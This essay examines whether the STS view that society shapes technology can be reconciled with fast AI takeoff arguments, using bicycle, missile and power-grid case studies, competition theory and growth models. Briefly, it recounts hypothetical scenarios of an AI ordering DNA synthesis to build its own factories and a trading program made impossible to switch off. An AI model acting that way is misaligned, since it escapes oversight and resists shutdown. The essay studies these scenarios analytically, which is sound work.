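# Can the social shaping of technology be reconciled with a fast AI takeoff?

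## What the two accounts of technological change claim

The social shaping of technology is the view that social, economic and political choices influence how technologies are designed and the direction in which they develop. Sociologists and historians developed it in science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how people make and use science and technology. A fast takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far greater ability within days to about a year or two. Most people who expect one think it would be caused by an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates as a result. Many of them also think that nobody could do much to steer events once the takeoff had begun.

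The two ideas look hard to combine. If people shape every technology they make, it is not obvious how a technology could escape its makers' control within a year. If one could, what sociologists learned from studying refrigerators and missiles may be a poor guide to it.

### Social shaping and its target

Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, traces the phrase to *The social shaping of technology* (1985), an essay collection from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman. Social scientists had mostly asked how technology affects society. MacKenzie and Wajcman thought these researchers had skipped the prior question of what shapes technology.

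Researchers on the social shaping of technology opposed technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows its own logic, drives social change, or both. Wajcman recalls in *TechnoFeminism* that many of the field's early members had "a simple polemical purpose", which was to end the influence of a naive version of this idea.

The mature position is milder. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in the *Introductory essay* to the second edition, accept part of determinism as a theory of society, namely that technology changes how people live together. The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with creating feudalism because it let horsemen fight at full speed without falling off. This way of fighting required costly horses, armour and training, which only a landed warrior class could sustain. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England.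 A technology is one cause among several, and its effects depend on the society that adopts it.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reject determinism as a theory of technology, the assumption that technical change comes from outside society because it follows science or some momentum of its own. People often treat Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, as close to a law of nature. MacKenzie and Wajcman explain such momentum by competition. A firm in a competitive market has to keep innovating to survive, and the threat of war puts the same pressure on states. So a technology can be thoroughly shaped by society and still look unstoppable to everyone racing to build it. This difference between being socially shaped and being freely chosen matters a good deal for AI.

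MacKenzie and Wajcman also do not claim that a society can have any technology it likes. They preferred the word "shaping" to the more popular "construction", which can suggest that there was nothing solid there to begin with. Materials limit what people can build, and bridges can fall down. In almost every case they know of, no single group dominated the outcome, and sponsors often got something other than what they had asked for. The American military, for example, wanted smaller electronics but at first backed a different approach from the integrated circuit that eventually succeeded. Social influences can also include the way a profession rewards its engineers, not only class or party politics.

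MacKenzie and Wajcman also criticise their own 1985 first edition for focusing mostly on society's influence on artifacts and neglecting artifacts' influence on society. By 1999 they regarded technology and society as parts of each other. Both editions open with an article by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that some technologies suit some political arrangements better than others. For example, he suggests that an energy supply based on plutonium might push a state towards heavier surveillance to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this forecast failed but the form of the argument still holds.

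The evidence for social shaping consists largely of case studies, and MacKenzie and Wajcman doubt that these alone will persuade a determinist. They argue against determinism anyway because people who believe that technology simply happens to them stop asking how to shape it and ask only how to adapt.

### The takeoff argument

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the case for a takeoff twenty years before the 1985 collection. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion"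 would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Good wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article on Gizmodo notes that later writers often drop this condition.

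Good's famous paragraph doesn't specify a speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 version that does, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Two years after they match human researchers, their speed doubles. They now do two years of work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Hutter, a computer scientist, expects physics to stop the doubling well before speed becomes infinite, but points out that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the change could still be vast.

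The weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) notes that every improvement makes AI better at finding more, but the easiest improvements run out first. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the balance between these two effects the centre of the dispute. If the returns on improving AI are poor, the process dies out. If they resemble the returns the world economy already earns on its discoveries, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If they are high, one system may pull far ahead of everyone. Yudkowsky associates the middle position with the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long online debate that began in 2008.

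Yudkowsky's own case for high returns starts from the fact that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science and computing in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could improve itself by rewriting its own software or buying more hardware.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Simplified from *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, it goes like this:

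1. People build an AI system of roughly human ability.
2. Its success attracts money and talent, so the effort that goes into improving it rises, while further improvement gets no harder.
3. The system soon reaches "crossover", the point past which its own work drives most of its further improvement.
4. From then on each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, and the difficulty does not grow fast enough to cancel this.
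5. Within minutes to years of reaching human level, the system is far beyond it.

The guide's author does not think the argument holds, and says its most disputed assumption concerns the approach to crossover. Promising projects often attract extra money and attention without becoming the main source of their own progress. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time. A feedback loop that weak takes a very long time to build up. The loop is stronger at a company whose AI does a large share of its research.

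More recent versions of the fast-takeoff account depend less on a machine that improves itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Their argument mainly requires that AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. Once it can, they expect roughly a century's progress in a decade even if the software feedback loop never starts, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. They estimate that the cognitive labour AI supplies is growing more than twentyfold a year. Their argument is about a large new research workforce, so it can be true even if Good's explosion never happens.

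### Fast, discontinuous and out of control

Authors mean different things by "fast". Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A rise within a year is therefore fast in the broader sense given at the start, but moderate in Bostrom's. A century of progress in a decade would be extraordinary, but it would take too long to count as fast in either sense.

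A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend on some measure. Progress can become very fast without one, for example if the time AI takes to double in ability shrinks steadily from a year to a month. A discontinuity also need not lead to further progress, since the field could stall after one breakthrough delivers ten years' expected gains at once.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down AI systems that matter. It does not follow from speed alone. Yudkowsky says that a very fast takeoff is not necessarily bad, since the result depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, and he defends his claims about AI's goals separately from those about its growth. The table of contents of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper likewise lists AI takeover separately from the technology explosion, as one of several challenges. People could also lose control without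 a takeoff. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagines a share-trading program, far from general intelligence, that has arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin a wide range of powerful firms.

Speed does affect control, though. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear experiment, without claiming that AI resembles it. In Chicago in December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite until the neutron count began to double every two minutes. He shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. A slightly more reactive pile, able to sustain itself without the small share of neutrons that emerge late, would have doubled every tenth of a second and reached fourteen doublings in under a second and a half. Growth is smooth in both cases, but only the slower growth leaves time to push the rod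 back in. Fermi chose the slower growth because he understood the physics beforehand, and Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands AI that well.

### Four questions about any technology

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating four questions as one. The refrigerator illustrates the differences. *Direction* is what people build, such as a refrigerator with an electric compressor or one that runs on a gas flame. *Pace* is how fast the technology improves, such as how quickly new models come to use less power. *Adoption* is how fast it spreads to most kitchens. *Control* is who can redirect or stop it, including whether a government can make manufacturers give up a harmful coolant and whether owners can unplug their machines. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, refrigerators might spread to every home over decades while hardly improving, or a laboratory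 could make them ten times better without selling any.

Research on social shaping mainly explains the direction and adoption of technology. Its proponents care about control because they want a democratic politics of technology, but their cases mostly concern why a design turned out as it did. They say less about pace, with some exceptions. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting short-term production targets, so any large technical change threatened them. They also report that when reformers tied rewards to profit in 1965 without fixing the price system, innovation slowed further. Institutions can evidently set the pace of technological change as well as its direction.

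The takeoff argument is mainly about pace, from which its proponents draw conclusions about control. The fastest versions hardly depend on adoption. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI doesn't need to win over customers or get organisations to change how they work. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to start building its own molecular factories.

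Takeoff theorists know that society might intervene, and several of them deliberately set the possibility aside. Yudkowsky leaves monitoring regimes out of his analysis to avoid a circular debate, in which one side says an explosion doesn't matter because regulators would prevent it, then says a failure of regulation doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible. Hutter thinks people's reluctance to go ahead is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, though not very likely, and then assumes that they will go ahead. This is a sensible way to study returns on research. It yields an estimate of how fast AI could improve if nobody got in the way, and Yudkowsky accepts that a forecast of real events might have to include the obstacles.

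### Inevitable, and yet open to steering

Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing great harm, tend to treat advanced AI as inevitable and ask society to steer it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues deny that the outcome is predetermined, because trying to change it would then be pointless. They also argue that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI offers benefits and gives competitors an advantage, and they focus on designing AI with benevolent motives. Forethought asks on its home page, *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, what people can do now to prepare. Preparing for a technology resembles the adaptive attitude that MacKenzie and Wajcman blame on determinism.

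Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds the same mixture in a video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as a force acting on Americans from outside and then proposes a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich in response.

A person can believe, without strict contradiction, that the pace of AI is beyond anyone's control while its direction is still open. That person then needs to explain why social choices can affect an AI system's goals but not the speed at which companies build it. The usual explanation is competition. MacKenzie and Wajcman would agree that competition forces technical change, but would add that markets and military rivalries are social arrangements that have taken different forms in different places. Hutter comes close to the same view from the other side when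 he writes that resisting technology or market forces is politically very difficult but not impossible.

That leaves three possible relationships between the two accounts. They might contradict each other. If social choices always govern pace and control as well as design, an uncontrollable takeoff cannot happen. If AI improves explosively whatever anyone decides, determinism is true of at least one technology. The accounts might also concern different questions, so that a society could decide what kind of AI it gets but not how fast it arrives. Or each might hold only under certain conditions. Engineers, customers and officials have shaped technologies by learning what those technologies do and responding while change was still possible, which takes time. A takeoff needs AI that can do research, returns from that research that do not run out too soon, and people who keep supplying chips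 and electricity and permitting the work.

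## What case studies of past technologies show about social choice

Three of the most influential case studies of social shaping cover the bicycle, nuclear missile guidance, and electric power. In each, people chose between workable designs for reasons that engineering alone does not explain. But all three technologies developed over decades, so none is direct evidence of what people could do about a technology that changed radically in a year.

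### The bicycle

*The social construction of facts and artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) takes a rule from the sociology of science, that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way, and applies it to machines. It gives the example of X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which do not. If a sociologist explains belief in N-rays by the loyalties and ambitions of physicists, belief in X-rays needs the same kind of explanation, and it isn't enough to say that X-rays exist. By the same rule, "it worked better" does not explain why one design beat another, because people first had to decide what counted as working.

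In the 1870s the leading bicycle was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so makers made that wheel enormous to carry the rider further with each turn. Falls from it were dangerous. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* identifies several "relevant social groups", each with a shared understanding of the machine, including producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists. The danger was part of the appeal for the athletic young men, but women, who had to ride in long skirts, and older men considered the machine unfit to use. Pinch and Bijker call this difference in understanding "interpretive flexibility". Because the groups saw different problems, inventors offered different solutions, including tricycles, smaller front wheels and chain-driven rear wheels.

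The disagreement ended when the groups stopped seeing a problem that needed another design, which Pinch and Bijker call "closure". Advertisers helped by announcing that the safety problem was solved. *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes, summarises the air-filled tyre's less direct route to acceptance. John Dunlop promoted the tyre as a cure for vibration, but many people thought it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. The racers wanted it once it turned out to be faster. By 1898, nineteen years after the first chain-driven bicycle in Pinch and Bijker's account, riders took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

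The bicycle case is evidence about how social choice affects a technology's direction and, to a lesser extent, its adoption. It also shows a limit to social choice, since cyclists could decide that speed mattered more than comfort but not which tyre was faster. The cycling historian Nick Clayton later accused Pinch and Bijker of getting parts of the history wrong by trusting poor secondary sources, and they defended their approach in reply. The general claim that different riders wanted different things from a bicycle survives most such corrections, but the exact account of how the pneumatic tyre won is more easily undermined by them.

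### Missile guidance

A sceptic could accept all this and say that bicycles are a matter of taste. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) examines a harder case, the accuracy of American intercontinental missiles. Their typical miss distance fell from a mile or more in the late 1950s to around a hundred metres in the 1980s. This looks like a technology following its natural path, since everyone would seem to want more accurate missiles.

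MacKenzie found that the US Air Force and Navy did not always want the same missile accuracy. A warhead that lands a kilometre off will still destroy a city, so a country that wants missiles only to deter attack has little use for extreme accuracy, but one that wants to destroy enemy missiles in their concrete silos needs it. How much accuracy people wanted therefore depended on their view of nuclear strategy. Parts of the Air Force pressed for weapons that could hit silos. The Navy's leaders built their first submarine missile, Polaris, mainly as a deterrent and cared more about delivering it on time. They sought enough accuracy to destroy silos only later, with Trident II.

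Engineers had to win support even for the basic method. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's movement without any outside signal. In the 1940s, some physicists doubted it could work over long distances, because the instruments cannot directly tell gravity from acceleration. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years improving the instruments and persuading the armed forces to pay for them.

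MacKenzie's best evidence is a comparison with airlines, which also bought inertial navigation but wanted it to be cheap and reliable. Once it was accurate enough for airliners, makers concentrated on cost and reliability, and accuracy improved much less than it did in missiles. MacKenzie concluded that a steady technical trend resembles an institution in that it continues because people expect it to and invest accordingly.

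MacKenzie's case bears on the pace of technology as well as its direction, which is unusual for the field. How fast a technology improves depends on which improvement is measured, and people choose which improvements to pay for. The same caution applies to AI, where a rising test score partly reflects what developers have chosen to reward. But disputes over missile accuracy did not stop it from improving. By the time MacKenzie published, after four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union, the supporters of greater accuracy had largely won in the United States.

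### Electric power and technological momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes studied electrification from 1880 to 1930. He treated electric power as a system that included banks, laws, factories and engineering schools as well as generators. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how inventors searched for "reverse salients", the lagging parts that held back the rest of the system. In Edison's lighting system, one reverse salient was a filament that burned out too soon.

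Engineers in different places had much the same science but built different power systems. Chicago and Berlin had a few large power stations, while London had many small ones. Understanding Society reports that Hughes traced the differences to factors such as the boundaries between local governments and the interests of large customers. In his interview with American Heritage, Hughes said that the British valued their local governments highly and for many years protected them by rejecting large regional systems. According to Understanding Society, London's fragmented supply held back its industry, while Chicago's output grew quickly.

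Hughes also explained why such choices get harder as a system grows. Engineers train for it, factories make its parts and investors sink money into it. Hughes called the resulting resistance to change "technological momentum". It also affects companies. Hughes told American Heritage about a friend, a major inventor, whose employer encouraged him to leave and paid for his new workshop so that he could escape the firm's conservatism.

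Electric power is therefore evidence about direction, adoption and control. Momentum is the closest the founding studies come to the loss of control that worries takeoff theorists, but the causes differ. People lose influence over a power grid because so many of them come to depend on it, which takes decades. In a takeoff, they would lose influence because the technology improved faster than they could respond, possibly before most people had used it. Hughes's account still contains a warning for a fast-moving technology, since changing course is easiest before the large investments are made, when nobody knows much about the consequences.

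### What histories of single technologies leave out

Case studies are good for refuting the claim that only one design was possible, because they can recover forgotten rivals and show who wanted them. Showing that a rival would have succeeded is much harder. Understanding Society suggests that engineers could have made direct current work as the standard for electric power, given suitable breakthroughs. That may be true, but alternating current had a large practical advantage at the time because transformers could raise its voltage to send it cheaply over long distances, then lower it for use in homes. There is no way to test how much that advantage mattered in the 1880s.

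Case studies provide less evidence about pace. A historian who follows one technology has no second rate of progress to compare it with, unless the study includes a comparison like MacKenzie's airliners. Researchers also choose their cases, and a technology with a lively controversy and good archives makes a better book than one adopted without argument. A collection of such books can show that social choice sometimes matters a great deal, but not how often. None of the three technologies did any of the research that improved it.

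The political theorist Langdon Winner made a different complaint in his 1993 article "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Constructivists had promised to open up machines that other scholars treated as sealed boxes, and Winner thought they had found little of political interest inside. He argued that they explained where technologies came from but neglected their effects on people. They studied the groups that took part in a design and overlooked people who were affected by it but had no say. He also thought they paid too little attention to deeper economic and cultural causes and refused to judge whether one version of a technology was better than another.

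The constructivists answered the first point in 1996, when Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline published a study of what happened to cars in the rural United States after they left the factory. Some farmers at first fought the car as a "devil wagon". Later, others jacked up the back axle and used the engine to run washing machines and saws. Users kept changing what the car was for after manufacturers had built it, and the car in turn changed life on the farm. Bijker's later work also paid more attention to power.

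Winner's points about absent groups and deeper causes have held up better, partly because people sympathetic to the approach agreed with them. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe the approach as centred on the agency of social groups and try to add an account of social structure. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* follows the original bicycle example into the late twentieth century and finds that the "relevant social groups" are described in too little detail to connect a bicycle's design to the wider society. Philosophers were also divided, and Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, contrasts Winner's rejection of the approach with the work of Andrew Feenberg, who used some constructivist ideas in his own philosophy.

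Omitting structural pressures is a serious flaw in case studies of AI. A close study of one laboratory could show its staff arguing over what to build and settling the matter among themselves, but it might never show why they considered only options that would keep pace with a rival.

### Small scales, large scales and competition

As a doctoral student at Cornell, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wanted to explain long trends such as Moore's law. He recalled in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his department called this technological determinism, a straw man that nobody serious defended. He responded with a 2015 paper arguing that scholars mostly used "determinism" to dismiss claims they should have examined.

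Dafoe distinguishes several kinds of determinist claim, and described some of them to 80,000 Hours. The mildest is that people can pursue political aims through design. The wide, straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is Hughes's idea of momentum. A third, from Winner, is that societies drift on the unintended consequences of successive inventions, and neither a plan nor a fixed logic determines where they end up. The strongest claims come from writers such as Jacques Ellul, who thought that the demand for whatever works best increasingly determines people's choices.

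Someone can accept the mild claims and reject the strong ones. The government that built the Paris boulevards chose them deliberately, although later Parisians had to live with them. General arguments about "determinism" tend to miss this.

Dafoe also notes that researchers who study a few people over a few years usually conclude that ideas and decisions matter, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries usually find trends that no decision seems to disturb. Constructivists have suspected the second group of seeing forces that aren't there because they look at the evidence from too far away. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares them to scientists who study water. One shows that wind makes ripples, another shows that rocks make waves, and a third notices that the water level follows the Moon. The first two would be wrong to reject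 the third's finding just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon does it.

The comparison shows that a determinist needs to identify a mechanism that works through people. Dafoe proposes military-economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition limits which technologies and social arrangements survive. A community can at first do what it likes with a new technology. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, its neighbours must copy the group or risk losing trade, territory or independence. Over a long enough period, only the arrangements that compete well remain, even if most people would have preferred others. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens a door and that competition "forces us through".

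Governments and firms usually respond to this pressure before they lose a battle or go bankrupt. They imagine what a rival would do to them and adjust, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before flying it. This makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe admits, because an observer could equally attribute the decision to an ideology of capitalism or national greatness. Walton (2019) gives the ideological explanation some support, observing in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative. People who believe that will race for a new weapon whether or not it would have decided a war.

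Dafoe chose Japan as a case in which the external pressure was plain. The Tokugawa government, which ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gun-making under central control and, in Dafoe's telling, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the skill disappeared. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to copy Western industry. The loss of firearms was less complete than Dafoe suggests, since Japanese farmers went on using matchlock guns against animals that raided their crops. This does not affect his main point, that Japan chose a different path and kept to it for two centuries until a stronger power arrived.

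Dafoe also draws on Hughes for the example of Britain's local power companies, which suited the country's politics until, under the strain of war, they became too costly and Britain moved to a national grid. Dafoe dated this to the Second World War in the interview and to the First in his paper. The paper's date is closer, because Britain began building the grid in the late 1920s. Constructivists use this case to show social choice, and Dafoe follows it for a few more decades, to the point where Britain abandoned the arrangement it had chosen.

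These cases are also retrospective, and Dafoe picked them because they illustrate his thesis well. They give only limited support to a strong determinist conclusion, because the delay lasted two hundred years in Japan and several decades in Britain. A delay that long would transform the prospects for making AI safe.

Dafoe presents his thesis as one case of a more general idea, that some environment always selects among technologies. For the bicycle, that environment was riders with different tastes, and for Japan it was a foreign navy. On this view, constructivist and determinist accounts differ mainly in who or what does the selecting and how much choice it leaves.

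### A statistical test of competition and adoption

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt new technologies faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this with far more data than case studies provide. They tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in more than 150 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption by the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway. They stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country would not appear backward for sending fewer telegrams after it got telephones.

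To measure competition, they used the concentration of power among states:

$$\text{concentration}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_{i,t}^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is country $i$'s share of the world's power resources in year $t$, averaged over six measures, including military spending, urban population and energy use. The number of countries is $n$. The result is 0 if all countries are equally powerful and 1 if a single country has all the power resources. Milner and Solstad argue that a low value means more competition, because more states have a realistic chance of winning a dispute.

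The paper explains the link with a model of domestic politics. Established firms lobby against a new technology that would disrupt them, consumers favour it, and the government weighs what each side offers. The technology would also help the government survive a challenge from abroad. As such challenges become more likely, the government gains more from adopting it, and the firms have less reason to resist because a defeat would hurt them too.

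The data fit this account. When concentration falls one standard deviation below its average, from about 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in adoption rises from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. That is about 31 per cent faster, enough for units per person to double in a little over twelve years instead of a little over sixteen. The effect is larger than those of civil war, war between states or a comparable change in how democratic a country is. It grows by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad leave out televisions and cash machines, which have little use in a conflict.

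The main regression uses 82,567 observations but fewer than two hundred different values for world concentration, because every country has the same value in a given year. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of observations implies. Milner and Solstad repeat the test on 188 yearly world averages and find that concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Past concentration also helps to predict later adoption, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that adoption drives concentration, although a third factor that changed slowly over two centuries could have affected both.

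Sweden is another example. Its parliament had rejected public money for railways for more than twenty-five years, and opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War began in October 1853, and the parliament that met the following month soon approved large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. It was already well known that trains could carry troops, so a new discovery about railways does not explain parliament's change of mind. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

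These findings support Dafoe on adoption. Rivalry sped up adoption by roughly a third, so the pressure he describes was far from irresistible. The findings don't support a similar claim about invention. Milner and Solstad looked for a link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies and did not find one. Many countries can rush to buy railways without anyone inventing the next technology sooner. An intelligence explosion would be an acceleration of research, so the finding on adoption cannot show that competition would cause one.

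### Competition over AI

Dafoe's conditions suggest that societies are unlikely to refuse AI for long. It promises both economic and military advantages, and the firms and states that develop it watch each other closely. If he is right, a country could do without advanced AI only as long as its rivals let it. The start-up Mechanize goes further in an essay that treats the eventual automation of all work as settled. Dafoe also thinks each breakthrough has a natural period in which it is likely to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that the main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing power, and that somebody would soon have found them once computing was cheap enough.

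Features that barely affect competitiveness remain open to choice. A company can decide how its AI speaks to children, and perhaps how much effort goes into safety research, without falling far behind. Dafoe thinks it is important to try to develop protective technologies early, as if the seat belt had been invented before the car, but he warns that this is difficult. Finding two paths that would both work is already hard, and somebody must then predict where each leads and persuade funders to back the better one.

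However, a fast takeoff fits awkwardly into this theory. Selection by competition explains what survives over decades or centuries. A takeoff within a year, inside a few companies, would be a small-scale event by Dafoe's standard, and at that scale the ideas and decisions of particular people matter a lot. Dafoe seems to agree. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because so much in pivotal moments depends on who is in the room. Competition might make it nearly certain that somebody builds very powerful AI, but still leave a few executives and officials with real choices about how to build it. Those choices would be a form of social shaping, though not the democratic form that MacKenzie and Wajcman hoped for.

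Critics of determinism think the argument's premises already concede too much. Dotson (2015) regards the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as undemocratic, and asks what social conditions lead citizens to hold it. Dafoe is aware of a similar objection about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, which holds that people who speak of AGI as certain to come deprive citizens of the chance to imagine something else. He replied in the interview with 80,000 Hours that reformers with a naive picture of what they can change will waste their effort on the parts of the system that are most resistant to change.

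The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether people can change the competition itself. Under Dafoe's own theory, competition is the obvious place to intervene, and he discusses regulating it in his 2015 paper. He also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era. So the strength of competition varies, and treaties, alliances and market rules could affect it.

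Milner and Solstad give some evidence that when a few states hold most of the power, they find it easier to agree to keep a technology from others. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad also think their account of rivalry may fit less well for the most advanced technologies, such as the machines used to make computer chips. Advanced AI depends on those chips, so an agreement among the few countries that control their supply could weaken the pressure to race, though it would leave everyone else with little say in the result.

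## What models of a fast takeoff assume about society

Competition may explain why companies and states keep building AI, but not how quickly research would go once AI did most of it. Takeoff theorists estimate that speed with mathematical models. Managers, investors and governments decide the size of several terms in the equations, though no term stands for society itself.

### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth model

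Bostrom's model is a single ratio, as *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, it offsets the added effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last.

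The ratio helps to organise the argument but is hard to test, because Bostrom gives no unit of intelligence. Most later modellers track software efficiency instead, meaning the amount of AI work that a company gets from a given amount of computing power. They adapt a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, $A$. On the right, $R$ is research input and $\delta$ is a constant measuring researchers' productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

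While people do the research, a higher $A$ only slows further growth. The philosopher Toby Ord works out what changes when AI takes over. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the number of AI researchers equals computing power, $C$, multiplied by efficiency. Putting $R = CA$ into the equation gives:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better software now lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also leaves them with harder problems. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the first effect is larger and progress accelerates even without new chips. Researchers usually write this condition as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

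Ord notes that the equation describes a growing number of AI workers, who need not become more intelligent, and suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### A worked example

As an illustration and not a forecast, let $\lambda$ be 0.6 and $\beta$ be 0.4, so that $\lambda - \beta$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 1.5, and let the first doubling of efficiency take 180 days. Each doubling then takes $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. The second takes 157 days and the tenth 52. The ten doublings take about 1,040 days in total, after which the same chips do roughly a thousand times as much AI research as at the start.

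If $\beta$ rises to 0.8, $\lambda - \beta$ is −0.2 and $r$ is 0.75. Each doubling then takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take almost ten years. AI does all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough to cause an explosion.

Suppose next that a regulator halts research for 75 days after every doubling.

| | Ten doublings, no wait | Ten doublings, with wait | Tenth doubling, no wait | Tenth doubling, with wait |
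|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$ | 1,040 days | 1,790 days | 52 days | 127 days |
| $\lambda-\beta = -0.2$ | 3,630 days | 4,380 days | 627 days | 702 days |

The wait adds 750 days to the first ten doublings whether progress accelerates or slows down, which is 72 per cent more time in the accelerating case but only 21 per cent more in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, the proportional effect is larger for the next ten doublings, which would take about 260 days without the wait and about 1,010 with it. With the wait, doublings never come faster than one every 75 days, however good the software becomes.

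The length of the delay depends heavily on whether research stops. If the laboratory kept working and 75 days were only the minimum gap between doublings, the rule would have no effect until the eighth doubling and would add only 46 days to the first ten. It would still prevent the rapid doublings that would otherwise follow.

Without the wait, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after about 1,390 days. Nobody expects this, and Ord takes such results as a sign that something outside the model must intervene first. He also proves that if every trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however much each trip achieves. Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario of ever-shorter doublings therefore needs a loop with no minimum time per trip.

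Ord thinks that a minimum time for each round of improvement is likely even without regulation. AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Progress might therefore accelerate for a while, settle at a fast but steady growth rate, and eventually level off. This would not make the takeoff safe, because even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, society would face a decade of progress every year.

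### Estimates of the returns to research

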